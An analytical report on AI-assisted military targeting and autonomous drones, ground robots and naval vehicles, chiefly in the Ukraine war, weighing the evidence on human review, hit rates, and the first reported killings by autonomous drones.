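A single reviewer working around the clock without a break would have about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets in a day. Twenty reviewers sharing the work on the same schedule would have about 29 minutes for each. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) mentions a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that pace, the same twenty people would have 72 seconds for each.

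Neither figure for the first day is a good measure of the review, because staff can prepare strikes on fixed sites long before a war. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets. A lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Staff may have spent many hours on an air base over several years, and the 86 seconds don't include that time.

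The calculation can also overstate how well a target was checked. Woodcock and Dorsey summarise a documentary interview with a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran. Developed targets were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years, but by the analyst's account many files went longer without review. Someone could spend 29 minutes checking the coordinates and choice of weapon in such a file without learning that the building had changed hands. Knowing when somebody last used fresh evidence to check what each building was being used for would be more useful than knowing how long the file was reviewed.

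Little work can be done in advance on mobile launchers and other targets found during the fighting, so the time available to review them on the day matters more. However, reports of actual review times are disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing *The Washington Post*, think early reports that reviews for Israel's Lavender system lasted only seconds are likely wrong.

### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs information that the software has not already used. If the software proposes a building because a database lists it as a barracks, rereading that entry won't show whether it is still correct, but a recent photograph of children in the yard might. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir upgraded Maven after the Minab school strike so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This could catch old files,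 but the system is still checking itself.

The reviewer also needs to see what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias from what it calls the triage trap. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives and shows only one "best" target. Even a careful commander may then approve the wrong target because nothing on the screen suggests another explanation.

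Having time to review a proposal helps only if the reviewer is competent, which includes knowing what a camouflaged launcher looks like and in which conditions the model tends to fail. Reviewers also need enough authority to reject targets. A junior officer who is allowed to reject a target but has to explain every rejection to an impatient superior will probably reject fewer. The unit also needs to record what the software proposed, what evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed. Investigators could then compare approvals with later findings about the sites, and could easily identify a reviewer who had accepted 400 proposals in a row without opening a source.

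These conditions help define meaningful human control. Lushenko quotes a similar list from the political theorist Elke Schwarz. It includes adequate information about the target, the system and the context, as well as predictable and tested technology, trained operators and a chance to intervene in time.

Lushenko notes that people often use "meaningful human control" interchangeably with "appropriate human judgement", and that there is no settled way to measure either and little international consensus on them. Meaningful human control is also awkward to apply to decision-support systems, since they do not fire weapons. A commander could fully control the missile without understanding much about why the software selected the building as a target.

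### Is approval enough?

Supporters of human approval point to training and procedure. An article in *JUSTICE*, a law journal, recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise anomalies, along with procedural safeguards and a culture of critical use, which it says the Israeli military already has. The West Point and Israeli results support part of this case because they show that military personnel do not always defer to software.

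Woodcock and Dorsey argue that human approval tends to become a formality because the software produces more targets, leaves less time to check each one and presents its results in a form that discourages questions. They defend the "friction" that planners want to remove, since it gives staff room to doubt and verify. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough.

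The two sides are partly discussing different things. Experiments test how an individual responds to advice, whereas Woodcock and Dorsey mainly discuss the organisation around that individual. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing orders could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, even if no operator has automation bias. A formal requirement for approval does not prevent this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so it doesn't help either.

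The evidence suggests that approval can stop errors when the reviewer has a separate source of information and is free to refuse, but a signature alone is weak proof that anyone checked. Approval also does little to limit total destruction. Shereshevsky gives the example of a staff that used to find 100 lawful targets a year and now gets 50 a day from software. Even if every target is lawful, the army may destroy far more than before, because the law does not limit how many military objectives it may attack.

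### Compared with people working alone

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. *Out of three or four in a room* recounts an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Staff had misread intelligence that included eight hours of drone video and mistaken an innocent driver for a bomber. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford scholar and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

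Keating's main example is a CNN report from September 2026 that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report about its cargo. Someone discovered the error when military aircraft were already in the air, which shows that a late check can work. Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, but that label is premature because CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI.

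Individual disasters cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate. A fair test would give the same cases, for which researchers know the correct answers, to people alone, the software alone and people using the software. The cases should include civilian sites with old military records, decoys and targets that software tends to misread. The participants should be serving officers working under realistic time limits. The test needs the software-only group because, as Lushenko notes, some studies have found that human–machine teams do worse than the better of the two does alone.

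For each group, researchers would need to report at least the share of civilian objects it approved and the share of real military targets it rejected. For the mixed teams, they should also report how many of the software's errors people caught and how many of its correct answers people overturned. Armed forces could run such a test on past cases, but they would first have to establish what was really at each site, using better evidence than the original target file.

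Even if AI clearly lowered the error rate, it would not guarantee fewer wrongful strikes. Suppose an unaided staff approves 50 targets a day and 10% are wrong, while a staff with AI approves 600 and 5% are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from 5 a day to 30.

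## How autonomous are drones in the air?

In most drone attacks in Ukraine a person still picks the target, but software increasingly flies the last part of the attack. By 2026 both sides were also testing drones that pick targets themselves, and one such Russian drone reportedly killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Jamming is a major reason for the shift toward autonomy.

### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

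The pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone sees through its camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio. When a jammer transmits noise on those frequencies, the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the link often fails on the final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers disrupt its drones.

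A drone flying at 100 km/h takes nine seconds to cross 250 metres. In that time a lorry at 60 km/h travels 150 metres, so a drone that holds its last course will probably miss. There are three broad ways round this problem.

One way to avoid radio jamming is to replace the drone's radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as it flies. Radio noise does not affect light in a glass fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. It does not make the drone more autonomous, since each one still needs a pilot. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* reports that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian drones use such cables, but does not explain how it got these figures.

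Visual navigation replaces satellite positioning, which jammers also attack. It guides a drone to a place but does not select a target there. The drone compares its camera's view with stored satellite images, or estimates its own movement from how the ground shifts between frames. Errors in the second method add up, so a drone that misjudged distance by 2% would be a kilometre out after 50 km unless it recognised a landmark. Snow, fog, identical fields and greater height make recognition harder. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres, and later up to 300.

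With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems could recognise and lock on to targets from about 1 km on average in combat. They usually hit somewhere on a tank, not necessarily its weakest point. The software can lose a vehicle behind smoke or switch to a similar one beside it. If the link has failed, the pilot can't call off the attack when an ambulance pulls up next to the target. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

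None of this protects a drone from a net or a shotgun. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of the effort to stop drones.

### Hit rates and drones per hit

If every drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit. CSIS's interviewees in Ukraine's forces and drone industry put the success rate at 10–20% without guidance software and 70–80% with it.

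More recent figures come from weaker sources. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a Russian Telegram channel's estimate for the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from the same company. Long-range drones do far worse because they must cross Russia's air defences. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), drawing on the London think tank RUSI, says Ukraine uses 100 to 150 of them for every ten that get through.

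| Type of drone | Success rate | Drones per hit | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no guidance software | 10–20% | 5–10 | Interviews in Ukraine |
| The same, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | Interviews in Ukraine |
| Small drone with guidance software | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | Interviews in Ukraine |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | Under 1.4 | Sales pamphlet |
| Hornet | Over 80% | Under 1.25 | Russian Telegram channel |
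| Long-range drone | 7–10% get through | 10–15 | RUSI |

These are averages, and a commander may want more certainty. Seven drones that each have a 15% chance of hitting the target give only a 68% chance of at least one hit, while two drones with a 75% chance each give 94%.

The interview figures are somewhat credible because people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them. But they are estimates from early 2025, not backed by published strike records, and some of the companies sell the software. CSIS concludes that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, although its own ranges imply between 3.5 times (from 20% to 70%) and eight times (from 10% to 80%). The gain over a highly skilled pilot is only 1.4 to 2.7 times.

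It is also unclear which flights the interviewees' 70–80% success rate covers. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes or is shot down on the way to its target. Suppose half of all drones come within sight of a target, and guidance raises the hit rate of that half from 30% to 80%. Success per drone launched then rises from 15% to 40%, and the number of drones needed per hit falls from about seven to 2.5. That is a large improvement, but 40% is still well below 70–80%. The interviewees may have been describing mainly the drones that came within sight of a target.

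### Who picks the target

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI software, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, assessed in June 2025 that machine learning was still doing narrow tasks rather than running whole missions. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for "middle-strike" drones, which hunt supply vehicles far behind the front.

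The Hornet loitering munition is the main example. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in about three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. The Azov officer told TWZ that the software on such drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but the unit's policy is that the operator decides. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) describes a crew working this way. The operator puts a cursor on a vehicle and confirms, and the drone guides itself to impact. Starlink terminals on some drones help crews keep a link at ranges of up to 250 km.

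A rule, rather than a technical barrier, keeps a person in the loop here. Outsiders can't easily check how well crews follow it, because video of a drone hitting a lorry looks much the same whether or not a person approved the strike.

The pilot's click may also be a weak check. A Ukrainian drone pilot told Radio Svoboda that the AI can spot and draw a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see (Martyshchenko, 2026). A pilot who approves that target is relying on the software's label, like an analyst who accepts Maven's detections without looking closely.

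How much the software improves the results is uncertain. The deputy commander of the unit Okunev visited said the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week, but he gave part of the credit to better tactics, more experienced crews and closer work with intelligence. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, as assessed by analysts. A hit rate cannot be calculated from this figure and the 10,000 Hornets, because the two cover different periods and analysts can count only strikes that leave public evidence.

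### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Molniya is a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, and a pilot normally steers it. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said this one had no pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

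By their account, the operators chose in advance to attack a particular gas station. They loaded the drone with terrain images for navigation and software trained to recognise certain kinds of object, including propane tanks. The drone selected which part of the station to hit only once it was close, and the tanks were the most likely choice.

The drone never reached its destination. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building beside the station. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore bad navigation, not a mistaken choice of target. Autonomy still mattered, because nobody could have turned the drone away when people came into view. However, having a pilot does not guarantee that a drone will be turned away from people. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving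 car on Kharkiv road and killed man* describes another Molniya that hit a moving car so precisely that someone was probably steering it.

The evidence comes from several places, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) helps to separate them:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Drones of this kind carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer costing a few hundred dollars | Reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecks, and Nvidia identified them |
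| The drones had cameras but no antennas | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |
| The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting | Ukrainian account |
| The module held terrain images and code listing types of target | Ukrainian officials, who said it was unencrypted |
| The drone was heading for propane tanks | Inference by officials and experts |

The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in Kramer's article. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone without an antenna can also fly to fixed coordinates, and the camera and computer might serve only for navigation. The claim that software selected the target therefore depends mostly on the code. An outside laboratory could test that claim if Ukraine released a copy of the code.

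The account is still plausible. Ukraine says it found similar wreckage before the attack and that Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, had reported that Jetson modules handled terminal guidance in other Russian drones.

If the account is right, the Molniya fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because sensor data matched a general profile of a propane tank and triggered the attack. Under the American directive, a lawyer could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous because its operators had selected a specific target group, the tanks at one gas station.

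### Was it the first?

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also limits the claim to deaths inflicted by Russia. Two earlier cases make both qualifications necessary.

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya the year before. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 among the weapons involved and described it as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that one had attacked in an autonomous mode, though many news stories reported this as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone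 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button.

The other case is a Ukrainian test from about mid-2024, which New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the source, a drone manufacturer named Kokhanovskyy, said there was no connection to the drones and no video. Evidence of the deaths must then have come from elsewhere, such as another drone watching the area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed.

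The 2024 test is the clearest reported case of machines searching an area and killing people without a person choosing the targets, but the account depends on one person in the industry. The Zaporizhzhia case has named victims and physical evidence, though human operators had narrowed the attack to a single site. The Libyan case has the weakest evidence of the three for both autonomy and deaths. Older weapons such as Israel's Harpy also complicate any claim that one of these cases was the first.

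Ukraine has continued its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were trying out drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza noted in August that no deaths had been reported from the drones' attacks.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another without a person directing each one. Drones launched together are not a swarm if each flies its own mission. Suppose six drones set off to attack six guns and one crashes. If they are flying separately, the gun assigned to the crashed drone survives. In a swarm, another drone can take over that target, or two can coordinate to avoid hitting the same gun.

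This coordination usually needs radio links, which can be jammed. The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of drones. With *n* drones there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six drones have 15 possible links, 25 have 300 and 100 have 4,950. Designers can limit the traffic by having each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but then no drone has complete information.

Headlines often use the word "swarm" loosely. Ukraine said that each of the 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb had its own pilot, which makes the operation a coordinated raid rather than a swarm. Six drones over Zaporizhzhia reportedly transmitted nothing, so they could not have been coordinating by radio. Ukrainian analysts suggested in 2025 that drones might instead recognise each other by camera. They had found Russian V2U drones with brightly painted wings, but paint alone is weak evidence.

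Israeli media reported that the army used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, but few details are public. As of March 2025, CSIS had found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. Six months later, *The Wall Street Journal* described a Ukrainian unit that had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. Typically, one drone scouted and two carried bombs. People set the target area and approved the attack, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. This counts as a swarm by the definition above, though a very small one. The software let three people do work that had taken nine.

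### Interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shahed-type drones, which cost far less than most of the missiles that can shoot them down. Ukraine therefore sends up small interceptor drones to ram them or explode beside them. A human pilot has to find a small target, often at night, and steer into it at high speed. Software can take over the search, the approach and the last few seconds of flight.

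Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports a combat test in the Kharkiv region in which an AI-guided interceptor destroyed a Shahed drone. Fedorov, then defence minister, said the system automated 95% of the process from launch to destruction and required one click from the operator. It is unclear what the 95% measures. If it means steps or minutes, the remaining 5% may still include the most important decision, whether to attack. One interception is also too few to estimate a hit rate.

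Russia's jet-powered drones are harder to intercept than its propeller drones. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h can catch a propeller drone flying at 180 km/h from 5 km behind in two and a half minutes. It can't catch a jet drone flying at 400 km/h from behind, so it has to start ahead of the target and meet it, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

Ukraine shot down 55% of the jet-powered drones in September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). That figure covers air defence as a whole, so it is a poor measure of how often an interceptor hits. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) describes a mixture of fighter jets, other modified aircraft and dispersed ground teams. Judging the interceptors themselves would require knowing how many of them crews launched for each drone destroyed.

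Autonomy is easier to accept when intercepting drones than in ground attack, because the target has no one aboard and few civilians usually fly over a war zone. An interceptor could still kill people by mistakenly attacking a friendly helicopter, or by damaging a Shahed that then falls on houses.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

Air forces are also developing much larger drones to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry extra missiles or sensors. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. A pilot can't steer a second jet by hand while flying the first, so the pilot or a controller assigns the drone a task, such as searching a patch of sky, and software flies the drone.

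Two American drone prototypes first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026, General Atomics said its aircraft had flown for more than four hours while mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace, carried out commands from an operator on the ground. An air force could therefore change the software without replacing the aircraft.

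Software has also flown a fighter designed for a human pilot. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI agent from the German company Helsing control a Gripen E in practice combat beyond visual range. The agent manoeuvred the jet and signalled when to fire, while a safety pilot sat in the cockpit. On one flight, the opponent was a real Gripen.

Live weapons tests followed in late 2025. The Turkish company Baykar said that its uncrewed Kızılelma had destroyed a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile in November. In December, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat did the same in Australia, working with two crewed aircraft. An F/A-18F fighter shared tracking data with the MQ-28, which moved into position and fired after receiving authorisation from an E-7A radar plane. The trial showed that the three aircraft could work together, but because the target was a drone on a test range,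 it did not show that software could tell an enemy jet from an airliner.

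## What can uncrewed systems do on land and at sea?

Ukraine's ground robots now complete about a thousand missions a day, most of them supply runs. At sea, Ukraine's uncrewed boats have sunk several Russian warships and shot down aircraft. People steer most of these machines by live video, so their autonomy is limited. Underwater vehicles need more autonomy because radio hardly penetrates seawater.

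### Why ground robots lag behind aircraft

A ground robot has more obstacles to avoid than a drone flying at 100 metres. It has to get round craters, stumps and wire, and its operator or software has to judge whether the ground will bear its weight. This is difficult for software because a shallow puddle and a flooded shell hole look much alike on camera. The camera also sits low, so a small bank can hide the ditch behind it, and rubble or undergrowth partly covers the people and vehicles that recognition software has to identify.

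Trials are a limited guide to how ground robots will perform in combat. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) notes that Ukrainian robots are often first used on the hardest terrain in combat, and that a vehicle suited to a town may fail in dense woodland.

Blocked radio signals are a bigger problem for ground robots than for aircraft because the robots' antennas are low. An aerial drone that loses its signal can climb to regain it, but a ground robot may be stuck in a crater or on an open road. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the zone where drones attack almost anything that moves. Robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, so a 20 km trip takes at least 80 minutes each way, and the operator needs a working link throughout. Crews switch between radio, the Starlink satellite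 service, fibre-optic cable and relay drones.

According to Bidochko, most ground robots that people call autonomous follow a preset path or steer round simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Developers are working on robots that can navigate without satellites, recognise hazards, and carry on or return when the link to their operator fails. Greater autonomy would mainly save labour, because each extra machine now generally needs another operator.

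### Supply, evacuation and losses

Drones have made the last few kilometres to the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry ammunition, water and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back. *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi) reports that until recently Ukrainian forces used them only dozens of times a month. Defence ministry figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) show 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports 31,398 missions in October.

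The early growth came from more units using robots. Bidochko reports that 117 units used them in January and 230 in May, which works out to 64 and 61 missions per unit.

The totals leave out failures because units log only successful missions. Each success earns points that the unit can exchange for equipment, which gives units a reason to overcount, although the system is supposed to verify each mission. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Figures for robots lost are scarce, but a manufacturer said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

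Bidochko argues that such losses can be worthwhile, since a destroyed robot does not add a casualty. In one case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64 km mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to collect a wounded soldier from about 12 km away, an average of 2 km/h. An FPV drone hit the robot, which also briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

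Successful rescues like these are more likely to become public than failed ones. Broader evidence comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, which reports that its robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and that robots now carry out all its evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers. Using a 2024 model, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of robots could cut losses in supported units by up to 30%. No published casualty count confirms this forecast.

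Robots also lay and clear mines. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* reports that Ukraine's National Guard has used drones to place 143,000 mines and other obstacles, but this total includes those placed by aircraft as well as by ground robots.

Russia also uses ground robots, and Ukraine's figures for how many it has hit conflict. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports more than 3,000 hit between January and mid-September. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) puts the year's count above 4,000 by late November. Yet the General Staff's total for the war since 2022 was only 3,213. The larger number may include damaged robots or count some twice.

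### Attacks without infantry

Combat makes up only about 2% of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. In the best-documented robot assault, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke in the Kharkiv region in December 2024. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) analysed the assault for the US Army.

The brigade began planning five months earlier. It studied Russian jamming and the terrain to choose routes, and rehearsed with operators who had to coordinate several machines. It then sent more than 50 uncrewed systems. Large drones watched the area, laid mines and relayed radio signals, while small FPV drones helped direct the ground vehicles. Some of those vehicles reportedly carried heavy machine guns, and others carried anti-tank mines to explode inside Russian strongpoints. The Russians lost the positions,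 and Ukrainian soldiers moved in to hold them. Mud stopped two machines, but Russian fire reportedly destroyed none.

Boyer describes the force as remotely controlled, though AI software helped with targeting and the last part of the approach. The analysis draws on press reports, several based on interviews with the brigade, so the claim that Russian fire caused no losses comes mostly from the attackers themselves.

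A later attack apparently failed. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* cites Russian Telegram channels that counted 28 armed robots in the attack in early November 2026. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight were built to explode. The channels said Russian forces repelled the attack, and *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) credits Russian drones with stopping it.

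President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry for the first time (The Insider, *Robots in arms*). Holding ground is harder, and a Ukrainian army spokesperson told Small Wars Journal (2026) that there is never enough battery life or ammunition. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers in an operation near Lyman that autumn, but Axe (*Armored assaults aren't dead*, 2026) gives most of the credit to infantry who arrived in armoured trucks and held the ground.

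Ukrainian officials say a person must decide when an armed robot fires. One told Small Wars Journal that letting robots make that decision among civilians "would be a very dangerous development". Existing technology can already blur the line between a person's decision and the software's. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a machine-gun robot to Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot rolled ashore and fired on targets. Bidochko describes its targeting as "AI-assisted", which could mean that software chose the targets, or only that it kept the gun on a target the operator had marked.

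### Boats and the horizon

The sea surface is much easier to navigate than a field. It has few obstacles, charts show most of the fixed ones, and an autopilot can follow a list of positions for hundreds of kilometres. However, waves rock the camera and hide low objects.

Communication is the harder problem. Radio of the kind that carries video travels roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. For antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the maximum distance in kilometres over open water is about

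*d* = 4.1(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

A boat with an antenna one metre above the water can reach a 30-metre mast on shore from about 27 km away. Ukrainian boats travel many times farther, so they need a satellite link or a relay aircraft.

An autopilot can steer an uncrewed boat across the sea, but a person generally steers the attack by video. In October 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) showed journalists its Sea Baby boats, which crews controlled from screens in a van. The SBU said AI helped the weapons on a newer version distinguish friend from foe.

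### The Black Sea campaign

Ukraine, which has almost no large warships, began sending uncrewed boats carrying explosives against the Russian fleet in 2022. It has since used uncrewed boats to ram ships, attack the Crimean Bridge, lay mines, launch small aerial drones and fire anti-aircraft missiles. The July 2023 attack on the bridge killed two civilians.

More recent uncrewed boats have travelled farther and fought other boats. *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine's navy says the Sargan 3000 has also beaten two Russian uncrewed boats. *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) describes the sinking of a corvette, a small warship, in Libya.

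| Date | Russian loss | Weapon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Missile corvette *Ivanovets* | Magura V5 boats | Ukrainian video |
| February 2024 | Landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* | Magura V5 boats | Ukrainian video |
| March 2024 | Patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* | Magura V5 boats | Ukrainian video |
| December 2024 | Mi-8 helicopter | Missile fired from a Magura boat | Ukrainian military intelligence and video |
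| May 2025 | Su-30 fighter | Missile fired from a Magura boat | Ukraine claimed two; Russian bloggers reported one |
| July 2026 | Patrol ship *Izumrud* | Sargan 3000 boat | Zoria |
| November 2026 | Corvette *Merkury*, in Benghazi | Uncrewed boats | Satellite images of the capsized ship |

Attacks usually involve several boats because defenders stop some of them. Video of the attack on the *Ivanovets* shows boats striking one after another, the later ones hitting an already damaged hull. For the *Merkury*, Altman and Rogoway cite an Associated Press report that defenders destroyed at least four boats and two others hit the ship. Global News' *Ukrainian drones hit Russian warship at Libyan port, Zelenskyy says* gives Zelensky's figure of seven boats, which is consistent with that report. The Associated Press also reported that the boats came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya, but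 Altman and Rogoway could not confirm whether they were launched from land or from a ship.

In the attacks on aircraft, the operator of a remotely controlled boat had to find the target and fire a semi-autonomous, "fire and forget" heat-seeking missile.

Russia responded by placing barriers across harbour entrances, adding guns to ships and sending aircraft to hunt the boats. It also moved many ships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk, farther east. Then it built its own uncrewed boats. In August 2025 one hit the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* near the mouth of the Danube. Russia said the ship sank, while Ukraine acknowledged the hit and casualties.

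Missile strikes help explain the Russian withdrawal, alongside attacks by uncrewed boats. Ukraine sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, with anti-ship missiles in April 2022. In September 2023 its cruise missiles badly damaged a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol, and struck the fleet's headquarters. Satellite images showed warships leaving for Novorossiysk within weeks, months before boats sank the *Ivanovets*. Earlier boat attacks had damaged ships and probably added to the pressure to leave, but missiles had already made Sevastopol dangerous. The boats then made it riskier for the remaining ships to sail or anchor near Crimea.

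Attacks with either weapon also depend on knowing where the ship is. Satellite photographs can show a ship at its berth, but attacking a moving ship requires more recent information. American officials told reporters in 2022 that US intelligence had helped Ukraine locate the *Moskva*, while the Pentagon denied providing specific targeting information. The extent of outside help to Ukraine in the later boat attacks is not public.

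### Why submerged vehicles need more autonomy

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. At low frequencies, a signal falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance in metres of roughly

*δ* = 250/√*f*,

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz this is 2.5 metres, so less than 2% of the signal's strength is left at a depth of ten metres. At a million hertz it is 25 cm. Video needs higher frequencies still, which fade within centimetres, as do satellite-positioning signals. Navies do send text to submarines at very low frequencies, but only slowly and from enormous antennas on shore.

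Sound travels far better than radio underwater, at about 1.5 km per second. A message to a vehicle 15 km away takes ten seconds, and the reply takes another ten. An acoustic link carries little data, and the sound may reveal the vehicle to an enemy. A fibre-optic cable can carry video but limits how far the vehicle can go. A vehicle using neither has to surface or raise an antenna to make contact, and between contacts it has to estimate its position from its speed and heading.

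Uncrewed underwater vehicles work well for surveys. In 2003, American and allied teams used small REMUS vehicles to search for mines in the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. Each vehicle navigated autonomously along programmed lines and recorded sonar images, which people later examined to decide what was a mine.

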